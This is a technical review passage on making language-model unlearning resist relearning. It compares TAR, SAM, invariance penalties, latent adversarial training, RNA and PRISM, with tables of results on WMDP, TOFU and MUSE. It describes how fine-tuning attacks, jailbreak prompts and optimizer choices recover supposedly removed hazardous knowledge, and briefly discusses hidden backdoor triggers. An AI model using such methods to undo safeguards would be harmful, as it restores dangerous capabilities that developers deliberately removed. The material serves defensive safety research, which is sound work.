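*Distance Is Not Enough* tests the idea behind Siddiqui and colleagues' methods on language models, mostly with TOFU, and finds that distance from the original weights is a poor predictor of resistance to relearning. The clearest counterexample is the model that was never trained on the forget set. With Llama-3.2-1B, its weights are only about 3 away from those of the original model, because the original learned the TOFU facts in a short fine-tuning run that barely changed its weights. A model unlearned by selective pruning, which sets chosen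 weights to zero, is about 120 away. The attacker fine-tuned each on both forget and retain data for one epoch. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest, rose by 0.007 for the nearby model and 0.113 for the distant one.

Noise can also move the weights a long way while causing almost no forgetting. The researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to part of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved its weights by a distance of 404 but lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on retain data then lowered accuracy slightly more. The model therefore looks perfectly robust if robustness is measured by the change in accuracy under attack, but only because it had almost nothing to relearn. This objection doesn't apply in quite the same way to Weight Distortion, which used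 noise strong enough to destroy what the classifier had learned and then trained it on retain data.

The paper proposes a score for *which* weights moved, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). Let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the typical size of a layer's input $j$ on forget and retain text. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of weight $W_{ij}$ to each is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j}$$

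An input three times as active on forget text as on retain text thus makes a weight nine times as important to forgetting as to retention. With $D$ for the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the score is

$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

Protection against relearning is high when the permanent changes fall on weights that matter mainly for the forget set. The gradient on $W_{ij}$ contains the input $x_j$ as a factor, so fine-tuning on retain data hardly moves a weight whose input is near zero on that data, and changes to that weight survive. Xiao and colleagues' account of steep directions relies on the same factor. The protection weakens if the attacker also has forget data, because that data activates these inputs.

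The researchers compared the two predictors on 30 unlearned models, using the attack with both kinds of data. The table gives rank correlations with the amount recovered, where −1 would be a perfect predictor of resistance. FRP (forget-retain pruning), the paper's own unlearning method, zeroes the weights that matter most to the forget set and least to the retain set, so it is bound to get high scores.

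| | Distance | FRAG, as reported | FRAG, recomputed from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | −0.36 | −0.78 | about −0.6 |
| Without the 6 FRP models | −0.10 | −0.74 | about −0.3 |

The last column comes from ranking the models by the individual scores listed in the paper. This calculation reproduces the paper's figures for distance but not for FRAG, and rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the difference. FRAG still beats distance, but by much less than in the paper's headline result.

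The score also does little to distinguish the methods that this family of defences builds on. NPO, RMU and gradient difference change nearly every weight a little, and all score close to zero. Their scores can also rank them in the wrong order. When Llama-3.2-3B was made to forget 1% of the authors, RMU scored four times as high as NPO, but its extraction strength rose by 0.646 under attack, compared with only 0.068 for NPO. The paper acknowledges that FRAG separates pruning from these methods far better than it ranks them against each other. It doesn't report a score for SAM.

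Comparing FRP with selective pruning at the same distance, about 120, supports the point that placement matters. The attack raised extraction strength by 0.049 for FRP and 0.144 for selective pruning. But FRP's models were less useful to begin with, scoring 0.366 against 0.499, so this isn't a clean test either.

The knowledge can still be recovered after pruning. The next table shows extraction strength for Llama-3.2-1B after longer attacks, when the task was to forget 10% of the authors.

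| | Usefulness before attack | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forget set | 0.593 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.365 |
| RMU | 0.581 | 0.461 | 0.792 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.820 |
| FRP | 0.405 | 0.120 | 0.203 | 0.752 |

FRP is a little more resistant than NPO throughout, at the price of more than a quarter of the model's usefulness.

Siddiqui and colleagues' other predictor, the loss barrier, does no better on language models. It was exactly zero for all 42 models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or FRP, so it can't rank them. Only selective pruning produced any barrier.

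### Averaging models along a low-loss path

A barrier on the straight line between two models doesn't stop a curved path from going around it. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* joins two unlearned models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with the curve

$$s^2\,\theta_1 + 2st\,\theta_{12} + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad s = 1 - t, \quad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and trains the middle weights $\theta_{12}$ so that every model on the curve stays good on the retain set and bad on the forget set. The researchers then average the two ends with three evenly spaced models in between. If those lie at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way, the result is 37.5% of each end and 25% of $\theta_{12}$.

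The paper attributes the averaged model's resistance to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text to a smoother loss. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't measure the averaged model's sharpness. The averaged model also took two unlearning runs and a curve search to produce, so a single NPO model with the same total training would have been a useful comparison. Before the attack, averaging lowered accuracy on the forgotten WMDP questions from 24.1% to 21.5%, but both are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop isn't evidence of more forgetting.

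Averaging keeps the changes that several unlearning runs have in common and cancels those that differ. If two runs moved the weights equally far at right angles to each other, their midpoint would be 71% as far from the original. Unless $\theta_{12}$ pulls the average a long way out, the more resistant model is probably closer to the original, so distance doesn't obviously explain its resistance. Keeping only the shared changes might help if they cause the forgetting and the rest is noise from the random order of the training data.

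The study also examined models along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. For much of the way, the model behaved almost like the original. It then stopped reciting the text, and only later lost the facts. An attacker who moves the weights back along this line could therefore recover most of the knowledge well before reaching the original weights, so the total distance between the two models would overstate the effort needed.

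Smooth paths were common but didn't guarantee good unlearning. With RMU on the MUSE news articles, models along one such path had similar scores for recall and retained knowledge, but their PrivLeak scores ranged from −100 to +100. On TOFU, the highest barrier along the path fell from 18.1 for a 1B model forgetting 1% of the authors to 0.0 for an 8B model forgetting 10%, but the smoother paths joined models that had unlearned badly.

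## How does a one-step perturbation compare with simulating the attacker's training?

Models trained against dozens of simulated fine-tuning steps have withstood much longer attacks than models trained with SAM. But this training takes far more compute, and it fails against some attacks that differ from the simulated ones. Another approach adds a penalty computed on an unrelated task instead of simulating an attack. It holds up well when people fine-tune the model for other purposes, but SAM does better when the attacker trains on the forgotten subject.

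### Running the attack inside training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with an ordinary unlearning step, which doesn't need to resist fine-tuning. Theirs trains the model's activations on forget text to point toward random vectors, with a fixed vector for each token. TAR then repeats the following steps 750 times:

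1. Draw a batch of forget text that the simulated attacker never trains on.
2. Pick an attack at random from a small set. For biology there are six, combining three choices of data with two learning rates.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps.
4. Along the way, for example at every fourth step, use the batch from step 1 to measure how far the safeguard has decayed, and compute the gradient of that measure at the copy's current weights.
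5. Average these gradients, add a retain gradient, and use the sum to update the original weights.

If $a(\theta)$ is the total change that an attack makes to the weights, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\theta + a(\theta))\right] + \lambda_r\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ measures the decay. SAM's objective has the same form, except that its attack is a single step of length $\rho$ along the forget gradient.

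Like SAM, TAR applies the gradient from the attacked weights directly to the original ones, ignoring how $a(\theta)$ changes with $\theta$. Over 64 steps, this shortcut can matter a great deal. If the attacker uses gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, a fraction $(1-\eta h)^{64}$ of any change to the original weights survives the attack, which is 4% when $\eta h$ is 0.05 and 94% when it is 0.001. The exact gradient would therefore give more weight to changes in low-curvature directions, while TAR's gradient weights all changes as if they survived in full. These numbers are only illustrative because the simulated attackers use a version of Adam.

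### Why the defender maximizes entropy

Tamirisa and colleagues choose an $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ that maximizes the entropy of the model's predictions on forget text, which is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next token. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the 64-step run. They found that a more obvious choice, the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, taught the model to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which it quickly fell.

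Part of the reason may be that entropy can't exceed $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$ for this model's vocabulary, so the average entropy can only approach that limit if entropy is high at nearly every step. With an unbounded quantity, one enormous value at the start can outweigh low values later. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed loss used in the comparison was also capped.

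Tamirisa and colleagues say their method, TAR, aims to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value. This resembles the plateau that Fan and colleagues want, but TAR optimizes for it along the path of a simulated attack instead of in a small ball around the weights.

They also trained models with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. This is the most direct evidence on whether simulating more steps helps. With more simulated steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer and its plateau was higher. They didn't include a one-step version, so the experiment doesn't measure how much SAM loses by stopping at one step.

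### What TAR withstood

In the first release of the TAR paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed that TAR resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps. They had run 28 attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some 5,000. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-evaluated TAR later that year and found two problems, which the 2025 version of the TAR paper describes and corrects.

One problem was that prompts alone could bring back the supposedly removed knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to their retain data, which contained a significant amount of forget-set material. The problem disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the models.

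Resistance at 1,000 steps also depended on the order in which the attacker's examples arrived. A software bug had made the test attacks reuse example orders from the simulated attacks. With the bug fixed, the attacker's loss still stayed on its plateau for about 500 steps, but then varied from run to run. The 2025 version therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

Its main tests use Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 24 to 26 attacks per subject. Each attack runs for 500 steps, usually with 64 examples per step, or about 32,000 examples counting repeats. Fan and colleagues' main attacks used at most 60 examples. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions and, as a measure of general knowledge, on MMLU without the subjects related to the forgotten one.

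| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU, average after attack | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, average after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| TAR after the most successful attack | 68 | 38 | 36 |
| General knowledge, original → TAR | 67.3 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 56.5 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

On average, TAR does far better than RMU. But an attacker can try several settings and keep the best result, so the most successful attack matters more than the average. Against TAR, that attack recovered nearly all of the forgotten knowledge in biology and about half in the other two subjects.

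In the biology results, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, and the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. Each of those eight differed from the simulated attacks in its optimizer, learning rate, learning-rate schedule or type of fine-tuning. New data alone did not break the defence, since attacks with a biology corpus not used in TAR's training left accuracy at 24%.

Adding an attack to the simulated set can strengthen the defence. An early version of TAR was vulnerable to attackers who trained on retain data and forget data in turn. Simulating a 64-step version of this attack cut accuracy after the 500-step version from 58.7% to 29.7%, and average accuracy across all the attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore patch the weaknesses they find in testing, but attackers can look for others after the release.

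TAR lowered general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. In biology, the initial unlearning step caused 7.6 of the 12.6 points of loss, before any simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried a weaker setting, with $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} = 1$ instead of 4. It kept general knowledge at 62.5% and held average accuracy after the attacks to 39.9%, so most of the resistance is possible with a smaller loss of general knowledge.

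Low scores after an attack don't show that the knowledge is gone. When TAR keeps accuracy on the forgotten subject low, the attacked model also does badly on everything else. A version without the initial unlearning step scored 47.3% in biology before the attacks and 35.5% after, so training on the subject made the model worse at it. TAR seems to work partly by making the model break when someone fine-tunes it on forbidden material. That suits the defender, but an innocent user whose data contain some of this material could also end up with a broken model. Fine-tuning the biology-safeguarded model on clean economics text didn't break it, but raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose by only two points.

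### Asking the forgetting to be invariant

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, avoid simulating attacks altogether. They adapt invariant risk minimization, a method for training on several datasets so that the same final predictor is the best one for each of them. The usual version multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor $w$, fixed at 1, and penalizes any dataset whose loss would change if $w$ moved. Wang and colleagues add this penalty to the unlearning objective, with fine-tuning tasks as the datasets $D_i$:

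$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \left\| \nabla_{w}\, \ell_i(w \circ \theta;\, D_i)\big|_{w=1} \right\|_2^2$$

The idea is that if the model is already stationary on such a task, fine-tuning on it will disturb the forgetting less.

This condition is weaker than it sounds. If $w$ multiplies the scores $z_j$ from which the model computes its next-token probabilities $p_j$, the derivative for a correct token $y$ is

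$$\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$$

averaged over the data. It is zero when the model is neither too confident nor too cautious on average. For example, a model that always gives its first choice a score of 2 and the only alternative a score of 0 is 88% confident. If it is right 88% of the time, the penalty vanishes, but the gradient with respect to the weights can still be large, and fine-tuning can still move them a long way.

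The results are nevertheless strong. For the penalty, Wang and colleagues used only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr-7B models until convergence on each of six tasks, including mathematics, news classification and film reviews, and averaged UE on the WMDP biology questions over three points in each run. With RMU, UE fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.42 without the penalty and to 0.65 with it. With NPO, UE fell from 0.52 to 0.47 without the penalty, while with the penalty it started at 0.56 and stayed there. The models learned the new tasks about equally well with and without the penalty.

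On the MUSE news articles, fine-tuning an NPO model on common-sense puzzles raised VerbMem from 2.5 to 57.3, almost the original 58.4. With the penalty, VerbMem stayed at zero. Factual recall (KnowMem) was harder to suppress. After the same fine-tuning, it was 48.7 with the penalty and 65.0 without it.

It is less clear that invariance explains these gains, because one dataset was enough and using three gave no further improvement. The original method learns what several datasets have in common, so with only one there is nothing for the forgetting to be invariant across. Using the forget set for the penalty worked less well, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a conflict between being stationary on that data and forgetting it. They also suggest that the penalty may smooth the loss, which would make it more like SAM. Ordinary training on the same mathematics problems during unlearning would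 be a useful control.

The direction in which the weights move provides some evidence. Fine-tuning an NPO model moved its weights partly back against the unlearning direction, with a cosine of −0.41. With the penalty, the cosine was 0.09, so the movement was almost at right angles to unlearning. This is encouraging, but a cosine doesn't measure how far the weights moved, so it can't show what fraction of the unlearning was undone.

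### Direct comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared their method with SAM on Zephyr-7B by relearning on 60 random forget examples for one epoch. In the last column, a UE of 0.36, the same as the original model's, counts as no forgetting left.

| | UE before attack | UE after attack | Share of forgetting surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 | 6% |
| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 | 90% |
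| NPO with invariance | 0.56 | 0.50 | 70% |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0% |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 | 80% |
| RMU with invariance | 0.68 | 0.54 | 56% |

SAM performs better with both base methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SAM's use of prior knowledge of the attack, which seems right, because SAM's perturbation and the attack both come from forget data. Their own method used only school mathematics data, so the size of its benefit is more surprising.

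The ranking is more informative than the size of the gap. When Fan and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model, only 24% of the forgetting survived with NPO and SAM. However, the NPO-unlearned models differ, since theirs started from a UE of 0.74, and the attacks may have used different learning rates. The results for RMU with SAM are further apart, with Fan and colleagues' model falling to 0.42 after just 20 examples.

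Wang and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the six unrelated tasks. The original model's UE was 0.28. Plain NPO's UE fell from 0.73 to an average of 0.61, while UE fell from 0.72 to 0.70 for TAR and from 0.73 to 0.70 for NPO with invariance. TAR also kept slightly more general ability than NPO with invariance, scoring 58.6% on MMLU against 57.7%. The original model scored 62.4%. Training times differed much more, at 15 minutes for NPO, about two hours for NPO with invariance, and just over five days for TAR.

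These tests don't put SAM and TAR under the same attack. The next table compares how the three defences work. SAM's training time comes from Lang and colleagues' runs on MUSE, and the times for the other two come from Wang and colleagues.

| | SAM | TAR | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated change to the weights | One step of length 0.01 | 64 steps, up to about 115 or 230 in total | None |
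| Data behind the defence | Forget set | Forget and retain data, in sampled attacks | One unrelated task |
| Gradients per update | 3 | About 81 | 3 |
| Training time, relative to ordinary unlearning | 1.9 to 2.6 times | 486 times | 7.7 times |
| Main known weakness | Longer attacks | Attacks unlike the simulated ones | Relearning on forget data |

The distances for TAR are upper limits, calculated as before from its two learning rates and eight billion weights. If each weight's steps had random signs, the distances would be about 14 and 29, still more than a thousand times SAM's radius. TAR therefore tests the model at distances that real attacks reach, but only along the few paths it samples, while SAM in principle covers every direction within a very small radius.

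TAR's 81 gradients consist of 64 for the attack, 16 for measuring the damage and one for the retain loss. Counted the same way, a simulation of eight steps would need only 11. Invariance needs just one more gradient than ordinary unlearning, but Wang and colleagues compute that gradient on 48 mathematics problems at every step, which probably accounts for much of the extra time.

For a developer mainly worried about customers undoing the unlearning by accident, invariance looks like the better choice, since it matched TAR on unrelated tasks in about a sixtieth of the time. It is a poor choice against someone who deliberately trains on the forgotten subject. SAM takes little compute and helps against small attacks of this kind. TAR is the only one of the three with good results after 500 steps on forget data, provided the attacker doesn't try settings TAR doesn't cover.

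## How does perturbing weights compare with perturbing activations?

Training a model against changes to its activations also slows relearning somewhat, but the experiments covered here don't show whether it works better than training against changes to the weights. This is because they mostly pair the two kinds of perturbation with different forget losses, and the loss seems to matter more than the kind of perturbation. The difference is clearer in theory. An attacker who perturbs activations can choose a different change for each input, while one who perturbs weights has to use the same change for all inputs but can reach every layer.

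### Latent adversarial training

The imagined attacker changes the model's weights in SAM and TAR, but its activations in latent adversarial training (LAT). In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used LAT for unlearning, to train models to refuse harmful requests, and to remove hidden triggers.

Cut the model in two at some layer. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns a text $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g_\theta$, turns activations into predictions. For each forget text $x_i$, the attacker adds the change $\delta_i$ that makes the text as predictable as possible, and the defender trains the model to forget with $\delta_i$ in place. With gradient ascent as the forget loss, the attacker and the defender want exactly opposite things, so the objective is

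$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \ell_f\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i)\big) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

SAM's objective on the same texts is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_f(\theta + \delta;\, x_i) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

LAT takes the maximum inside the sum over texts, so the attacker picks a new change to the activations for each text, while SAM takes it outside the sum, so the attacker must use the same change to the weights for all of them.

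Sheshadri and colleagues call their version targeted because the attacker steers the model toward a particular unwanted output. Earlier, untargeted versions only pushed the model away from the right output. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

The attacker takes several gradient steps on $\delta_i$ and shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer. The perturbation is applied to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Attacking four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, usually worked better than attacking one. For RMU, which pushes activations on forget text toward a random target, the attack worked best just before the layer where that target is set.

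When LAT is combined with RMU, the attacker perturbs activations to make the forget text predictable, while the defender minimizes the distance to RMU's random target. The two objectives no longer form a single min-max game, which may be an advantage over SAM, whose attacker only raises RMU's own loss and need not restore any knowledge.

### The link in one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an attacker changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the output changes by $\Delta W a$, which depends on the input. It also works the other way round. To shift the output on one input $a$ by any chosen vector $d$, the attacker can use

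$$\Delta W = \frac{d\, a^\top}{\|a\|_2^2}$$

because $a^\top a = \|a\|_2^2$. This matrix has length $\|d\|_2/\|a\|_2$, and no shorter one does the job. For $a = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$,

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.16 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has length 0.2. A weight change of 0.2 thus has the same effect on this input as an activation change of 1.

SAM's step has exactly this form when the batch contains one input, because the loss gradient with respect to $W$ is then $g_y a^\top$, where $g_y$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Adding this gradient to $W$, rescaled to length $\rho$, moves the output by $\rho\|a\|_2$ in the direction of $g_y$, just as a one-step activation attack with $\epsilon = \rho\|a\|_2$ would. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* cites theoretical work finding a duality between SAM and adversarial training, and the linear layer illustrates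 why such a link is plausible.

The equivalence ends once there is a second input. On another input $b$, the same weight change shifts the output by $d\,(a^\top b)/\|a\|_2^2$:

| Input | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $(3, 4)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(4, 3)$ | $(0.96, 0)$ |
| $(4, -3)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(-3, -4)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |

A weight change that shifts a layer's output for $a$ also shifts its output for similar inputs. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the output by $(1, 0)$ for the input $(3, 4)$ and by $(-1, 0)$ for the input $(4, 3)$. An activation attacker needs a change of length 1 for each. A weight attacker needs $(-1, 1)$ as the first row of $\Delta W$, which has length 1.41, about seven times the length needed for the first shift alone. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a weight change can produce any set of shifts on up to 4,096 tokens if their input activations are linearly independent.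 A forget set has far more tokens than that, so in general no single weight change at that layer can produce a chosen shift for every token.

An attacker who perturbs weights can change the later layers, while one who perturbs activations cannot. Suppose a network computes $v \cdot w \cdot x$, with activation $h = wx$ in the middle, and unlearning has set $v$ to zero. No change to $h$ affects the output, so LAT would reveal no vulnerability. Fine-tuning can restore the output in one step, because the gradient on $v$ is proportional to $wx$.

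So neither set of attacks contains the other in general, but LAT does give some protection against weight changes. Suppose no activation change of length up to $\epsilon$ at one layer restores the unlearned knowledge. Then no weight change in the earlier layers that shifts those activations by at most $\epsilon$ restores it either, because the later layers receive the same inputs in both cases. For RMU with a target at layer 7 and the attack just before that layer, this covers such changes in the first six layers, but an attacker who fine-tunes the whole model can change all 32.

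Adding the same vector to a layer's activations on every input counts as both an activation and a weight perturbation, because it is the same as changing the layer's bias, a constant that some layers add to their output. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest such universal attacks as future work because they might be easier to interpret. Universal attacks might also represent fine-tuning better than a separate change for each text does.

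### Relearning after LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. They added it to RMU and to a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss. The attack used only two examples drawn from the forget set. They trained on this pair for 20 steps and kept the highest accuracy from steps 5, 10 and 20. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs.

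| | Biology after attack | Cybersecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 | 31.0 |

LAT reduced relearning in all four comparisons. Without LAT, relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 59.9% with LAT. With LAT, relearning on just two examples still undid more than half of the forgetting on average.

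The individual gains are uncertain, because all four differences are smaller than two standard errors. The 7.3-point difference for RMU on biology is smaller than one standard error.

It is also unclear whether LAT slows relearning or just produces deeper forgetting initially. On the cybersecurity questions, the attack raised accuracy by 6.6 points both for RMU (28.4% to 35.0%) and for RMU with LAT (24.4% to 31.0%). With gradient ascent on biology, the LAT model gained more (26.9% to 55.4%) than the plain model (37.4% to 63.0%). LAT looks better when measured by the share of the gap closed, partly because it starts with a wider gap. Models with accuracy near 25% can still differ in how deeply they have forgotten, so the starting accuracies don't settle the question either.

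Adding LAT to RMU reduced general ability only slightly, lowering MMLU by 1.2 points and AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, by 2.1. But LAT seems harder to set up than SAM, which perturbs weights within a single radius. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT's results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and that training needed extra measures to stay stable.

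Fan and colleagues tested SAM on the same model and biology questions. After their attack with 20 examples, SAM had lowered recovered accuracy by 20 points for gradient difference and by 3 for RMU. LAT lowered it by about 7 points for both gradient ascent and RMU. These results suggest a hypothesis worth testing, that SAM suits losses on the model's predictions while LAT suits losses on activations. They don't establish it, because the SAM attack passed once over 20 examples while the LAT attack repeated two examples 20 times, the gradient ascent losses differ, and LAT's gain with RMU is mostly noise.

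LAT's results against prompts are stronger. A prompt can affect later layers only through the activations, and it can have a different effect on each question, so it is closer to LAT's imagined attacker than fine-tuning is. In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter by training it on a generic rewriting of the books and away from the original text. They then scored how familiar the model still seemed with the stories when the prompt tried to draw the knowledge out:

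| | Original model | Without LAT | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Spanish | 0.683 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.463 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Plot summary in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Book excerpt in the prompt | 0.705 | 0.032 | 0.028 |

MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9% when they added LAT. They didn't run a relearning attack on these models.

Models that resist prompt attacks may still tend to resist relearning too. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, finds that how well a model withstands jailbreaks aligns closely with how well it withstands relearning on forget data. It attributes this to both attacks using material related to the forget set to draw out the model's worst behaviour.

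### Noise that protects harmless questions

Activation noise can also serve a purpose that has little to do with relearning. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, study what happens when an ordinary question contains a word from the forget set. For example, a model that has unlearned virology might give a garbled answer to a history question because the question mentions a virus. The user has no access to the weights and isn't trying to recover unlearned knowledge.

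Unlearning teaches the model to associate words from the forget set with scrambled activations, so a single such word can disrupt an unrelated answer. The paper that proposes Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RNA adds small, independent Gaussian noise to the activations on retain text during unlearning. This trains the model to keep answering properly when its activations shift slightly.

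Averaging over activation noise penalizes the trace of the Hessian with respect to the activations, much as randomized smoothing does for weights. Activations have a few thousand dimensions per token, whereas the weights have billions, so random noise is less likely to miss the dangerous directions.

Dang and colleagues assume that a stray forget-set word shifts the activations like small Gaussian noise. As support, they plot the shifts along two principal directions and find a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred near zero. If the assumption holds, the change in the output is also Gaussian, with covariance $\eta\, \mathbf{J}^\top \mathbf{J}$, where $\eta$ is the variance of the shift and $\mathbf{J}$ measures how strongly the output responds to each activation. Adding noise during training should weaken that response.

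RNA significantly improved accuracy on questions containing forget-set words, while forgetting and ordinary performance stayed about the same. Dang and colleagues call this property retain-robustness and distinguish it from resistance to knowledge recovery. RNA doesn't train the model to keep the forgotten text forgotten, so there is no reason to expect it to stop a relearning attack.

*SAUL* protects retained knowledge in a similar way by perturbing the weights. It computes the retain loss at the nearby weights that harm retention most and the forget loss at the nearby weights that restore the most forgotten knowledge, with a separate radius for each. Fan and colleagues' version of SAM perturbs the weights only for the forget loss.

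### PRISM, which smooths both spaces

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* proposes PRISM, a method that combines SAM with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model on forget and retain text, and average its activations at one layer over all the tokens in each text.
2. Train the probe to tell the two kinds of text apart. Include activations that an attacker has shifted by up to 0.01 in every coordinate, in the directions that mislead the probe most.
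3. Freeze the probe and start unlearning. The forget loss is NPO plus a penalty that is high when the probe recognizes forget text as forget text.
4. Compute the gradient of this combined loss at SAM's perturbed weights, with a radius of about 0.01.
5. Remove the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient, then update the weights with both.

Step 5 resembles the projection in StableUN, except that PRISM removes that part even when the two gradients agree, while StableUN removes it only when they conflict.

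The smoothing in activation space is more limited than the name suggests. The attacker in step 2 acts on the probe, before unlearning begins. Unlike in LAT, the language model never has to keep forgetting while an attacker alters its activations. An attacker who downloads the finished model doesn't receive the probe, so they can ignore it.

The paper reports that PRISM increases the median distance between the activations of forget text and the probe's decision boundary by 24.9% relative to the original model, compared with 6.7% for NPO with SAM. But PRISM trains the model to satisfy this probe, so a good score on it is to be expected.

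The relearning results are more informative. On the Harry Potter books, the paper removed parts of PRISM in turn and attacked each version with 100 steps of relearning on forget data. Removing all three parts leaves NPO with a retain loss. Lower is better on the two forget-set scores, VerbMem and KnowMem, where the original model scores 99.7 and 45.9.

| Probe | SAM | Projection | VerbMem | KnowMem | Retained knowledge |
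|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 17.6 | 33.8 | 57.4 |
| No | Yes | No | 17.7 | 32.6 | 60.3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 15.7 | 29.1 | 58.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16.7 | 32.3 | 60.5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 11.1 | 41.0 | 62.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.8 | 33.0 | 63.2 |

SAM alone does not change verbatim recall. Combining it with the projection cuts verbatim recall by about a third, and adding the probe cuts it further. On factual recall, the full method does no better than plain NPO with a retain loss. The paper concludes that every component is necessary, but only the verbatim scores support this.

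Even the verbatim result needs some caution, because PRISM's scores vary a lot between similar settings. Verbatim recall after the attack was 6.8 for the full method, which used a radius of 0.008, but 11.6 with a radius of 0.01 in a separate test. Moving the probe from layer 23 to layer 21 raised it from 6.7 to 20.1, a bigger change than any component produced. The 4.3-point gain from adding the probe could easily come from such variation.

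The probe's benefit is clearest before any attack, when PRISM scored 49.6 on retained knowledge, compared with 36.5 without the probe and 32.8 for NPO with SAM. PRISM also stayed usable early in the attack, scoring 46.6 after 50 steps, when NPO with SAM had dropped to 8.7.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments on these books, raising SAM's radius from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced retained knowledge by about a third. With PRISM, the same increase reduced it by less than a tenth, from 46.1 to 42.6. Verbatim recall after the attack fell from 11.6 to 5.1, but factual recall did not fall (36.4 at the smaller radius and 38.1 at the larger). The smaller loss of retained knowledge fits the explanation that a larger radius makes the forget gradient overwhelm the retain gradient, since PRISM's projection prevents part of that. A developer who wants to use a large radius probably needs similar protection.

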